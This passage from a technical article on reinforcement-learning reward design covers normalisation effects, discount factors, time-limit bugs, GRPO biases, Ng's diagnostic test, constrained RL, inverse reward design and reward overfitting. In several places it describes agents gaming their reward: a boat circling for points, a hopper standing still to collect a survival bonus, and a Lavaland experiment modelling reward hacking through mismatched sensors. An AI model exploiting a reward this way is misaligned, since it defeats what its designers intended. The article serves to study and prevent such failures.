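The effect depends on details of the code. Many versions of PPO rescale their estimates of how much better each action did than expected, so that these have a standard size in every batch. This largely removes c before it can change the relative weight of the entropy bonus. Some other algorithms adjust β automatically to hit a target entropy, which also cancels a change of scale. In all these cases, raising one coefficient still changes the balance between terms.

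A designer can test for this kind of masking by restoring the old reward and lowering β instead. If behaviour improves as much, the reward did not need to change. Plotting entropy during training also helps, and Rahtz found entropy a much more sensitive indicator of progress than the reward per episode.

### Distant bonuses and the discount factor

Raising a bonus can also make up for a discount factor that is too low. At γ = 0.99, a reward's discounted value halves with every 69 steps of delay, because 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5. Doubling a distant bonus therefore raises its discounted value about as much as moving it 69 steps closer.

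Suppose a delivery robot ignores a bonus that it could earn in 100 steps, because at γ = 0.99 the bonus is worth only 37% of its face value. Doubling the bonus raises its discounted value to 73% of the original amount. So does leaving the bonus alone and raising γ to 0.9969. The two repairs are identical at 100 steps and very different at other distances:

| Distance of a bonus of 1 | Value at γ = 0.99 | Bonus doubled, γ = 0.99 | Original bonus, γ = 0.9969 |
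|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.90 | 1.81 | 0.97 |
| 100 steps | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 300 steps | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.39 |

With the doubled bonus, the robot will take too many risks for a delivery 10 steps away and still mostly ignore one 300 steps away. The designer may then add a bonus for long trips, and then another for medium ones, when a single change to γ would have worked for every distance.

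Raising γ usually makes learning less stable, so a designer may reasonably prefer the larger bonus if the distances hardly vary. But the size of that bonus then reflects a limitation of the learner, and it needs to change whenever γ does.

### Time limits treated as endings

Simulated robots usually train in episodes with a time limit, often of 1,000 steps. Some episodes end because the robot has fallen and can earn no more reward. Others end only because they reach the time limit, when a real robot would have kept walking. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues say in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that people commonly treat both as true endings.

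The mistake affects how the agent learns values. After each step, many algorithms move their estimate of the current state's value towards a target. For a task that should continue indefinitely, the correct target is

- r, if the step led to a true ending
- r + γv(s′) otherwise, including when time ran out

Here v(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. Leaving it out at a time limit means learning that nothing follows.

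Consider a robot that earns 1 for every step on which it stays upright. At γ = 0.99, staying upright forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. When time runs out, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but the faulty one is 1. The robot can't sense how much time is left, so the learner averages the two kinds of target. If a standing robot looks the same on every step and there are T steps in an episode, its estimate settles at the v that satisfies

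v = 1 + γ(1 − 1/T)v

| Time limit T | Discount factor γ | True value of standing | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 100 | 91 |
| 300 | 0.99 | 100 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 500 |

A robot that falls after 50 steps never reaches the time limit, so the error grows as the robot gets better. Pardo and colleagues saw this when they compared standard PPO with a version that could observe the remaining time, which is the right fix when the deadline is part of the task. Standard PPO often kept up at first and then levelled off. A designer who sees that plateau has good reason to suspect the reward.

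Raising the survival bonus, a fixed reward for each step without a fall, can partly hide the error. With T = 300 and γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1.33 raises the learned value of standing from 75 back to 100. If someone then corrects the code, that value becomes 133, and the robot may stand still instead of walking. Pardo and colleagues observed a related failure in a hopper trained without discounting and without time as an input. It stayed in place and collected its survival bonus.

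Survival bonuses are powerful enough to cover this error, though nobody has shown that designers use them that way. Reda and colleagues trained a walker with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 per step and tested every policy without the bonus. The policy trained with a bonus of 1 did far better than the others. With 0 the walker fell forward, and with 5 it balanced and never took a step.

A small grid world shows how the same error can look like a problem with the reward weights. Reaching one corner earns 50, reaching another earns 20, each move subtracts 1, and episodes last three steps. The standard learner always headed for the nearer corner. When Pardo and colleagues corrected the targets at the time limit, the agent always headed for the corner worth 50. Raising that reward far enough would also have sent the agent there, but it would not have fixed the error.

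They also found a published case in which a hyperparameter, rather than a reward, was wrongly blamed. Earlier researchers had reported that learning gets much worse when an agent stores too many past experiences for reuse, so the size of the store needs careful tuning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the result on one of the original tasks, a grid with a limit of 200 steps. When they corrected the handling of time limits, the agent learned much faster and the size of the store made almost no difference.

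### Length and weights in language models

Two more examples of the learner undoing or distorting a reward's intended effect come from language models trained with GRPO. In this algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer receives a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

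The original version of GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, but one is 200 tokens long and the other is 2,000. Each token receives a push of −0.005 in the short answer and −0.0005 in the long one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) argues that this weakens the penalty on long wrong answers, so the model can drift towards longer answers when it is wrong. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

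When wrong answers are getting longer, a developer can remove the division by length, which fixes the bias without adding a preference for brevity that the developer may not have. The more intuitive fix, a length penalty in the reward, may also shorten wrong answers, but it teaches the model to cut short correct reasoning that needs the space. With a penalty of 0.0002 per token, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens receives a reward of 0.6, while one of 200 tokens receives 0.96. Longer answers don't prove that the bias is responsible, though, since harder problems can need longer reasoning.

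The other problem comes from dividing by the standard deviation. *GDPO* (2026) shows that when a reward has several terms, normalising their sum can erase differences that the weights were supposed to create. Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format, and it writes four answers to each of two questions:

| | Rewards of the four answers | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1: two correct, all in the right format | 1.1, 1.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
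| Question 2: all correct, two in the right format | 1.1, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

The developer weighted correctness ten times as heavily as format, but on these questions training pushes the model equally hard towards each. Lowering the format weight to 0.01 does not change this. The rewards for question 2 become 1.01, 1.01, 1.0 and 1.0, and the advantages are still 1 and −1.

The weights matter when correctness and format both vary within one group. But as the model improves, more questions will resemble question 2, because the answers will all be correct. The developer may keep lowering the format weight and wonder why this has so little effect. *GDPO* addresses this by normalising each term separately before applying the weights, so that format counts for a tenth as much as correctness in this example.

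### Comparing the agent with a better run

With any of these faults, the designer must decide whether to work on the reward or on something else. In *Machine Learning Yearning* (2022), Andrew Ng proposes a test that needs only one good example of the behaviour. He describes a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off but lands more roughly than a human pilot. The designer computes the returns of both landings under the same reward function.

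If the human's return is higher, the reward function ranks the two landings correctly and the learner has failed to find the better one. If the human's return is equal or lower, the reward function is at fault, because a perfect learner would have no reason to prefer the human's landing.

Suppose the human lands with a jolt of 2 on some scale, 6 metres from the target spot. The trained helicopter lands with a jolt of 5, but only 1 metre from the target. The designer considers the human's landing better. With two invented reward functions, the test gives opposite answers:

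| Reward function | Human's return | Helicopter's return | Part to work on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 − 10 × jolt − 2 × metres | 68 | 48 | The learner |
| 100 − 3 × jolt − 5 × metres | 64 | 80 | The reward function |

Raising the jolt weight would be a mistake under the first reward function, even though the landing is rough, because the weight is already high enough that the human scores higher. Under the second reward function, it would be a mistake to train for longer.

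In his lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Ng puts a check of the simulator before this comparison:

1. If the helicopter flies well in simulation but badly in reality, work on the simulator.
2. If it flies badly in simulation too, and the human has the better score, work on the learning algorithm.
3. If the human's score is no better, work on the function that produces the score.

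Ng warns that without a diagnosis, whether people fix the real problem is largely a matter of luck. His example is a spam filter, but the warning applies at least as well to a robot with fourteen reward terms.

### When the comparison misleads

Ng's test compares only two runs, so a reward function can pass it and still have a serious flaw that neither run exposes. Take the boat from the finishing-bonus example, with a bonus of 60 and no discounting. A badly trained boat that gets stuck against a wall might earn 5, while a human who finishes the course earns 80, so the test points to the learner. The designer improves the learner, and the boat learns to earn 150 by circling. The test now points to the reward function, which had this flaw from the start. The test is therefore worth repeating after every repair.

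The discount factor can also change which behaviour has the higher return. For this boat, it is circling without discounting but finishing at γ = 0.99. The designer has to use the learner's own discount factor to check whether the learner has maximised the reward it was given, and should use the task's return, which is undiscounted here, to check whether the reward describes the task. A designer who computes only one of these returns may repair the wrong part of the pipeline.

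When the result of Ng's test points to the learner, the cause could be a bug, a hyperparameter, too little training or a missing input, and the test can't distinguish between them. For example, if the human pilot can feel the wind and the helicopter has no sensor for it, even a perfect algorithm may be unable to match the human.

Ng's test can also fail a reward that works, because a reward tuned to a limited learner may not give the highest return to the best behaviour. People who tune rewards this way should judge them by the task metric and use Ng's test only on a separate task reward. The strict view avoids this problem because it requires the reward to rank outcomes correctly.

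A single human landing may beat a single automatic one by luck, so it is better to compare averages over several runs from the same starting positions. For speech recognition, Ng similarly suggests testing every error and counting how many come from each cause. If 95% come from the scoring function, improving the search can remove only about 5% of the errors.

Finally, the test covers only the situations in which the designer runs it, so it won't reveal goal misgeneralisation, which shows up only in new situations.

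### Hand-written agents and probe environments

Some tasks have no human expert, such as controlling the twelve joints of a four-legged robot. Sometimes a designer can write a simple controller instead and run Ng's test on that. The controller only has to do better than the trained agent on the task metric. If a script that steers towards the goal and stops for obstacles also earns a higher return than the agent, the learner has failed to find a higher-return behavior that takes only a few lines of code to write.

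A hand-written script can also test the environment before anyone trains an agent in it. If the script succeeds using only the observations that the agent will receive, those observations are sufficient. Scripts that behave badly on purpose are useful too. In BIRD, a humanoid hopping backwards exposed a weak reference reward.

If the evidence points to the learner, the next step is to find the faulty part. PyTorch recommends starting with small problems whose best returns are known, and AgileRL supplies tiny *probe environments* for the purpose. Each is so simple that the designer knows the right answer and a failure implicates only a few lines of code. A basic series for γ = 0.99 might look like this:

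| Probe environment | What a working learner should find | Likely fault if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| One step, one possible action, reward 1 | A value of 1 | The value network or its updates |
| One step, observation of +1 or −1, reward equal to the observation | Values of +1 and −1 | Observations don't reach the network properly |
| Two steps, reward 1 at the end | A value of 0.99 at the start | Discounting or the passing back of values |
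| One step, two actions, only one of which earns 1 | A policy that picks that action | The policy's updates |
| Reward 1 on every step, cut off after ten steps | A value of 100 | The handling of time limits |

The last probe makes the time-limit error easy to see, because by the formula above a faulty learner would settle at a value of about 9.2 instead of 100. In a walking robot with a limit of 1,000 steps, the same bug lowers the value by only 9%, which is too little to notice by watching the robot walk.

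The idea works for language models too. AgileRL's *LLM Probe Environments* start with a task in which the model must always produce the same digit. A training pipeline that fails this task is not ready for a reward with several weighted terms. In the second task, the model sees a digit and must answer with a different one according to a fixed rule. Later tasks involve arithmetic and navigating a space over several turns.

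An agent can pass every probe and still fail on the real task. The probe environments are too small to expose a learning rate that is wrong for a large network, and they don't test a robot's simulator. *MDP Playground* partly addresses this with toy environments in which researchers can vary one source of difficulty at a time, such as delayed rewards, randomness or irrelevant inputs. An agent that starts failing when the delay reaches 50 steps probably has trouble learning from distant rewards, whatever their coefficients are.

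### Logging each reward term

The easiest check is to record every reward term separately. Miller calls the breakdown of the return her "primary debugging tool". Suppose a robot's total return stays at 200 for a million training steps, so that learning seems to have stalled. The breakdown may show that the speed term has fallen from 180 to 90 while the bonus for saving energy has risen from 20 to 110, because the agent has been learning to stand still.

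That suggests the weights are wrong but doesn't prove it. Walking well might earn 300, in which case the learner needs improving because it stopped at a behavior that easily earns 200. Scoring a recorded or hand-written walk under the same reward would show whether the weights or the learner is at fault, so the breakdown and Ng's test work well together.

Miller also recommends logging physical quantities, such as speeds, forces and the distance to the target, and which condition ended each episode. Editing the reward doesn't change how these are measured. If a designer doubles the speed weight, the speed term can double without the agent moving any faster, but the speed in metres per second shows directly whether it sped up.

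### When a coefficient is the right thing to change

PyTorch's guide, however, recommends changing the reward to address one limitation of the learner. The guide explains that one reward term may be easier to learn than the others, so the agent settles into behaviour that serves only that term. In that case, the guide recommends tuning the coefficients.

It also suggests multiplying terms instead of adding them. Suppose a robot gets one score between 0 and 1 for staying upright and another for speed. Standing still earns 1 + 0 = 1 under the sum, half the maximum of 2. Under the product it earns 1 × 0 = 0, so the robot can no longer do fairly well by standing still. The drawback is that a robot that has not yet learned to move gets no credit for staying upright.

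The PyTorch guide recommends decaying the weight of reward terms that are only there to help the agent learn. Knox would recognise these terms as shaping and might well approve of the decay, since the agent ends up training on the task reward. The guide also suggests intermediate rewards for tasks with very long horizons, but warns that they may be worth more to the agent than the true reward.

The guide doesn't put these remedies in a fixed order. Its first check is whether the implementation works on toy problems, which is compatible with looking for bugs first. It is less clear when to tune hyperparameters, because a sweep can take as much compute as a search over rewards. Faust and colleagues also found that a reward search can beat a hyperparameter search, which is another reason not to always tune the learner first.

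Sometimes the coefficient is at fault. Reda and colleagues changed the walker's survival bonus while keeping the learner the same. With a bonus of 5, the walker exploited the bonus and neglected every other reward term, and a search for bugs would have found none.

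## The case for not setting the weights by hand

Reda and colleagues' walker needed the right survival bonus, but hardly anyone who wants a robot to walk has an opinion on how much forward speed an upright step is worth. People have a better idea of their requirements, such as at most one fall in a hundred runs, and they can usually tell which of two runs they prefer. Some researchers conclude that designers should state these requirements and preferences and let an algorithm set the weights on the reward terms.

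Automated searches such as AutoRL and Eureka, which uses a language model, also spare the designer from setting the weights by hand, but they need a task metric to rank the candidates. A designer without such a metric can still set limits on behaviour, write a reward that works in a few familiar situations, or compare runs.

### Constraints instead of penalties

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer chooses one reward to maximise and a separate cost for each requirement. The agent has to find the policy π that will

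maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected cost and d is the limit. The usual training method gives the constraint a multiplier λ and trains the agent on the reward R − λC. During training it also keeps adjusting the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − d))

Here η is a step size. The weight λ rises when the agent exceeds the limit, so the cost counts for more, and falls when the agent stays below it, so the task reward has more influence.

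Suppose a robot may spend at most 1% of its steps on forbidden ground, so d = 0.01. With η = 10 and invented measurements, the first three updates are:

| Update | Measured cost | Calculation | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0 + 10 × 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 2.0 + 10 × 0.05 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.5 − 10 × 0.01 | 2.4 |

If the cost then settles at 0.01, λ stays at 2.4. The agent still trains on a weighted sum, but the designer chose only the 1% limit, which has a meaning outside the training run. The max(0, …) keeps λ from becoming negative, because a negative λ would reward the robot for entering forbidden ground.

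With these settings, λ can rise by as much as 9.9 in one update but fall by only 0.1, because the cost can't go below zero. If a bad early stretch pushes λ 2 points too high, it will take at least 20 updates without a violation to come back down, and the robot will be too cautious in the meantime.

Sometimes no fixed penalty can replace an explicit limit. Suppose a robot may spend an average of at most 1% of its steps on forbidden ground, and it can take either of two equally long routes. The first returns 10 but has 4% of its steps on forbidden ground, and the second returns 6 and has none. With a penalty of w for each percentage point, the first route scores 10 − 4w, so the robot always takes it if w is below 1 and never takes it if w is above 1. The best policy within the limit takes the first route on one trip in four, which averages 1% on forbidden ground and returns 7. A designer who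 raises w by hand will see the robot switch routes at w = 1 and never settle on that mixture.

The mixture satisfies the constraint only on average. Breaking the rule on one trip in four may be acceptable if the rule protects a lawn, but not if it protects people.

### Penalties and constraints in a video game

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tried both approaches on tasks modelled on those of video-game characters. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time.

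The first experiments used penalties. Each penalty's weight took one of seven values, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and an agent trained for 3 million steps on every combination. With only the marker requirement, all seven agents complied and many also did the task well. With the marker and lava requirements together, two of 49 agents complied and did the task well. With all three, none of 343 did.

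A finer grid or a guided search like AutoRL's might have found weights that work. Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge and better search can reduce the burden. Still, a designer who adjusts weights by intuition will try far fewer than 343 combinations.

They then used constraints and raised the number of requirements to five. The agent could solve the task while satisfying any one of them. With all five, it obeyed every rule but never learned to reach the goal. As with the car that stays parked, once the agent has found a harmless way to behave, nearly every attempt at the task breaks a rule for a while.

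Part of the difficulty came from a change that Roy and colleagues had made to keep training stable. When they gave the agent an impossible rule, never to touch the ground, the ordinary multiplier grew without limit and performance collapsed. They therefore rescaled the multipliers so that the multipliers and the main reward's weight always add up to 1. Each constraint has an adjustable number z, and its weight is e^z divided by the sum of e^z for all the constraints plus a fixed amount for the main reward, here 1. If all five constraints reach z = 2, the main reward's weight is 1/(1 + 5e²), or under 3%, so the agent has little reason to work on the task.

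The solution was to add success as a sixth constraint, requiring the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. The main reward's weight is then either its own share or the success constraint's multiplier, whichever is larger. With z = 2 for all six constraints, that weight is 16%. Agents trained this way reached the goal and satisfied all five requirements. The method also worked with four requirements on a larger map with buildings and uneven ground, though training took up to 50 million steps.

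The search over three penalties used about a billion steps in total, while a run with five constraints used 10 million. This comparison somewhat favors the constraints, since each agent in the penalty search trained for only 3 million steps.

### Thresholds chosen by feel

One objection is that a designer can choose the limit d by feel just as easily as a weight. Roy and colleagues mention earlier researchers who trained an ordinary agent to see what costs were typical, then set their limits accordingly. For a quantity such as the sum of squared torques, a limit of 4,000 is no easier to choose than a weight of −0.0002.

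They respond by using only costs that equal 1 on a step where the behaviour occurs and 0 on every other step. The average cost is then the fraction of steps with that behaviour, so the limit is a number between 0 and 1 that is easy to understand. To require a behaviour, the designer counts the steps on which it is missing. For example, requiring the agent to look at the marker at least 90% of the time means setting a limit of 0.1 on not looking.

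However, such a cost ignores severity. The simulated robot in BIRD that pressed on a patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons would comply with a 1% limit on excessive force if it pressed that hard on one step in a thousand. A designer who cares about the peak force needs to limit the force itself.

A limit on lava also means the same thing for every learner, so it belongs to the task in Knox's sense. The success threshold is less clear. Roy and colleagues explain that a strict value makes the agent put the task first, while a lax one only gets it moving, so a designer may choose the value for its effect on training. The method also adds a hyperparameter, the step size η. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Roy's doctoral thesis, includes this work and concludes that no universal solution exists and that each application needs its own choice of tools.

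### The written reward as evidence

Constraints help only with requirements that the designer has thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses the ones that the designer forgot. In its hypothetical example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to reach a target over dirt paths and grass lawns. She rewards progress and discourages driving on grass. The robot later comes across lava, which her reward doesn't cover, and drives into it.

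In Singh and colleagues' reward design problem, the learner is limited and the designer knows the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a limited designer instead. Their robot treats the reward Alice wrote as evidence about the one she intended. It works out which intentions would have led her to write that reward, given the places she had in mind.

Call the written weights v, a candidate for the intended weights w, and the environment Alice had in mind M. Let f(v) be the average totals of each feature, such as steps on grass, when the robot optimises v in M. The model assumes that Alice tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in M:

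P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β w·f(v))

The number β measures how good she is at this. At β = 0 her choice is random, and a large β makes her nearly perfect. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the robot's belief about the intended weights after it has seen the written ones:

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·f(v)) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior belief about w. Z(w) sums exp(β w·f(v′)) over every reward v′ that Alice could have written, so the formula compares her reward with the alternatives.

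An invented example shows what the robot can and can't learn. Alice's map has a six-step route with five steps on grass and a ten-step route entirely on dirt. Each step has a reward of −1, and under the reward Alice wrote, the robot takes the dirt route. The robot considers two possible intentions, an extra penalty of 2 for each step on grass or no penalty. The dirt route totals −10 either way, while the grass route totals −16 with the penalty and −6 without it.

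Suppose β = 0.5 and Alice has only two rewards to choose from, one for each route. She would choose the one she wrote with a probability of 95% if she dislikes grass and 12% if she doesn't care. Starting from even odds, the robot becomes 89% sure that she dislikes grass. It learns nothing about lava because no route on her map crosses any, so her reward is equally likely whatever the lava weight is.

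The robot also needs a cautious way to use this belief. Suppose a new map has a six-step route with two steps in lava and a ten-step route entirely on dirt. Every step is worth −1, and the robot assigns equal probability to each lava step adding −20 or +20. The lava route is then worth −46 or +34, an average of −6, while the dirt route is worth −10. A robot that maximises the average takes the lava route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have their robot compare the worst cases, −46 and −10, so it takes the dirt route. They admit that the same rule would make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and they expect that asking the designer will work better.

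### Tests in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They measured how often the robot entered lava.

One version of the experiment modelled reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain throughout training, but on the test maps lava produced the target's reading on one sensor and grass's reading on the other. A robot that optimised the reward as written could head for the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot was uncertain which sensor Alice had meant to rely on, so it went to a target that both sensors identified.

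In a harder version of the experiment, the robots had no lava sensor, only 50 raw measurements for each square. Robots that used inverse reward design still avoided lava much better than robots that took the reward literally. Both kinds did worse when the reward depended on a program that classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because the program sometimes labelled lava as the target.

These results show that the inference can work, but the researchers generated the written rewards themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether real designers make the kinds of mistakes assumed in the model. Lavaland is also tiny, and the method has to solve a planning problem for many candidate rewards, which would take a lot of computation for a legged robot.

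### When the written reward fails at home

Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward works in the environment where the designer developed it. If the reward fails there, the robot treats the bad behaviour as evidence of what the designer wants. Given the CoastRunners score as the reward and the original course as the development environment, the robot would infer that the designer probably wants the boat to circle.

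A defender can reply that designers usually watch the agent in the training environment, where a circling boat is easy to spot. Trial and error makes the reward work in the situations the designer watches, and inverse reward design makes the agent cautious in the others. In Hungry Thirsty, at least 11 of the 30 submitted rewards were valid with food and water in adjacent corners but not in opposite ones. Inverse reward design could help with those if the agent knew which layouts the participant had seen. It couldn't help with the five that were invalid even in the easier layout.

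Lowering β makes the robot trust the designer less, but someone still has to choose β. The model also treats the designer's errors as independent and random, whereas most of Booth and colleagues' participants had the same habit of ranking states by how good they are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave such systematic errors to later work.

### One reward for each environment

If a written reward only has to work in one place, a designer with five environments can write five rewards. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people do this and combined the results. For each candidate intention, their method multiplies together the probabilities of the separate written rewards:

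P(w | v₁, …, v₅) ∝ P(w) × P(v₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(v₅ | w, M₅)

The robot then plans with the average of the resulting belief. People still adjust the weights by hand, but they no longer have to find a compromise that works everywhere. In a room with a vase and no people, for instance, a wide range of vase weights works, and the weight for people doesn't matter.

Ratner and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Thirty people designed rewards for a robot in five grid worlds, and 60 set four weights for a simulated seven-jointed arm moving near a person, a vase and a table. Everyone designed rewards in two ways, with a separate reward for each environment and with a single reward for all of them. The researchers then measured regret in new environments, meaning how much true reward the robot lost compared with the best possible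 behaviour.

Averaged over the two studies, designing separate rewards took 51% less time than designing a single reward and led to 70% less regret, and participants rated the process 85% easier. Applying the same kind of statistical inference to the single reward lowered its regret, but it stayed significantly higher than with separate rewards, so the inference explains only part of the benefit.

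In further experiments, separate design had the clearest advantage when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With all five, each environment was as hard as the whole problem, and with two, both methods were easy. Separate design saved a significant amount of time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine.

Participants also had unusual help, because they could see the path the robot was supposed to take and adjust the sliders until it followed that path. The robot planned a new path after each adjustment without any training. A designer who has to imagine the right behaviour and wait hours for each agent to train may benefit less from the method, although the researchers expect it to be most useful where testing is slow, because it needs fewer rounds of tuning.

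### Scoring a reward against a ranking

People can also judge whole runs and leave the numbers to someone else. Muslimani and colleagues built their alignment score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, on such judgements. It compares a person's ranking of runs, or of gambles between runs, with the ranking that their returns produce:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

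Knox's driving reward gives 10 for success, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash, so it ranks a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash above parking. A person would probably rank parking higher. The two rankings of success, the gamble, parking and a crash agree on five of the six pairs, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

Changing the crash return to −100 lowers the gamble's return to −1 and raises the score to 1. A crash return of −1,000 also gives a score of 1, because the ranking only requires a value below −90. If the person also prefers parking to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash, the crash return has to be below −9,990, so neither value is low enough. A perfect score therefore means only that the reward agrees with the comparisons somebody thought to make.

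A designer can compute the coefficient without training an agent or having a correct reward to compare against. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient as long as the runs in each pair start from the same distribution of states. In Hungry Thirsty, coefficients computed from 12 runs closely matched those computed from 1,200.

In the Hungry Thirsty study, practitioners chose correctly 93% of the time with the coefficient alone and 95% of the time when a chart of the two rankings was added. They also rated their workload lower with the coefficient, at an average of 1.96 on a seven-point scale, down from 3.19. But they only had to choose between two finished rewards, which is much easier than finding the weights.

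### Eight weights for a lunar lander

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave eleven practitioners the harder job of setting all the weights from scratch. The task was Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags, and the reward had eight terms. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better run in each. The practitioners saw 15 of these pairs.

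The researchers randomly divided the practitioners into two groups. Both groups could see the return of every clip under their current weights, and one group also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained five agents on each participant's final reward and tested them over 125 landings.

| | Without the coefficient | With the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Landings between the flags | 20% | 63% |
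| Workload (1 to 7) | 4.07 | 2.81 |
| Adjustments to the weights | 49.6 | 44 |

The difference in landings is large but fragile. Without the coefficient, the average success rate and its standard error were both 0.20. For scores that can't be negative, the two are equal only when a single score is above zero, so almost all the successful landings must have come from one participant's reward. The reported p-values are 0.042 for landings and 0.018 for workload. The second is too low for a two-sided test with 11 people, so the tests seem to have been one-sided, which makes a significant result easier to reach.

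Even with the coefficient, people adjusted their weights 44 times on average. They were still tuning by trial and error, although they didn't have to train an agent after every change.

Muslimani and colleagues therefore also let an algorithm choose the weights. The coefficient jumps when a pair switches order, which makes it hard to optimise in small steps, so they replaced it with a smooth version called Soft-TAC. For each pair, Soft-TAC subtracts the other run's return from the preferred run's, multiplies the difference by a constant α and applies tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. Training maximises the average over all pairs.

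With weights learned from all 148 comparisons, agents landed between the flags 72% of the time. The standard method, which minimises cross-entropy, gave 60%, but with only five runs each, the difference could easily be chance. Lunar Lander's built-in reward, whose weights its designers set by hand, gave 100%, so the experiment doesn't show that learned weights are better than carefully designed ones.

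The researchers also used Soft-TAC in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. From 1,429 comparisons of lap times, it raised the weight for progress along the track from the default of 1 to about 7, and the average lap time fell from 275.7 to 270.0 seconds. The other weights stayed at the values earlier designers had chosen. From another set of comparisons, which ranked aggressive driving higher, it learned a collision penalty of about zero. If the people who compare the runs ignore safety, a learned reward can leave it out, just as a handmade one can.

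### Errors in the rankings

People make mistakes when they compare runs, and a reward that fits their answers will fit the mistakes too. Muslimani and colleagues reply that comparisons that strongly contradict the rest have little influence under Soft-TAC. Suppose α = 1 and the current weights put a pair in the wrong order by 3 points. The gradient of the loss with respect to that difference has a magnitude of about 0.95 under cross-entropy and about 0.01 under Soft-TAC. A few careless answers therefore have less effect, but so do a few correct answers about something rare, such as a collision.

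They also prove that, as α grows, random errors don't change which reward is best on average, provided that people judge each pair correctly more than half the time and there is enough data for the errors to average out. If five independent judges each get a pair wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. With an individual error rate of 60%, the majority is wrong about 68% of the time, and adding more judges raises that rate.

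Human rankings can also be wrong. Most people would have misjudged the robot hand that only seemed to be holding the object in the same way, and another camera angle would help more than a better formula. Even accurate rankings cover only the runs that people saw, and a strong learner may find behaviour that resembles none of them.

Ranking whole runs at least spares people from adding up rewards in their heads, which Booth and colleagues' participants did badly. But neither of the two studies of the coefficient tested whether people rank runs well. The first used the task metric to rank runs, and the second used a single researcher's comparisons.

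## Does a tuned reward still work when the learner changes?

A designer who tunes a reward coefficient by watching trained agents tunes it for one learner. Eventually someone changes that learner by raising the discount factor, replacing the algorithm, enlarging the network or training for longer.

People who tune the reward as part of the solution expect to retune it when the learner changes, since the best reward in Singh and colleagues' formula depends on the learner. People who treat the reward as a statement of the task see retuning as a warning sign. The task hasn't changed, so a coefficient that has to change must have reflected something besides the task. In its post on specification gaming, DeepMind (2020) separates algorithm design, which aims for agents that achieve high reward, from reward design, which aims for rewards that capture the intended outcome. If these jobs are separate,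 a good reward should suit any competent algorithm. If a reward suits only some algorithms, engineers may not be able to reuse it with others, and researchers may not be able to use it to compare algorithms fairly.

### What reward overfitting means

Booth and colleagues adapted their definition from supervised learning, where a model overfits if it does well on its training data and poorly on new data. A reward r₁ is overfitted to a set of learners D₁, drawn from a wider range D, if there is another reward r₂ such that

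E[M | r₁, D₁] > E[M | r₂, D₁] but E[M | r₁, D] < E[M | r₂, D]

M is the task metric, and each E is its average over agents trained on that reward with those learners. In words, r₁ beats r₂ with the learners the designer used and loses to it across the wider range. With invented scores:

| Reward | PPO | A2C | DDQN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 90 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| r₂ | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 |

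Here r₁ is overfitted to PPO, although it is still the better choice for someone who will use only PPO. Whether it counts as overfitted depends on which learners the wider range includes. Booth and colleagues say a reward can also overfit to an environment, so it might work on one map and fail on others.

A reward can state the task correctly, so that its best policy is exactly the right one, and still be overfitted, because some learners may never find that policy.

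### 5,196 rewards for one grid

To see how common overfitting is, Booth and colleagues returned to Hungry Thirsty on the six-by-six grid. They let each of the four reward numbers take one of nine values between −1 and 1, then removed rewards that plainly favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained ten Q-learning agents per setting on each reward for 2,000 episodes, varying either the discount factor (0.99, 0.8 or 0.5) or the learning rate (0.25 or 0.05). The score was the total number of fed steps over training, so a reward gets a low score if agents learn a good policy from it slowly.

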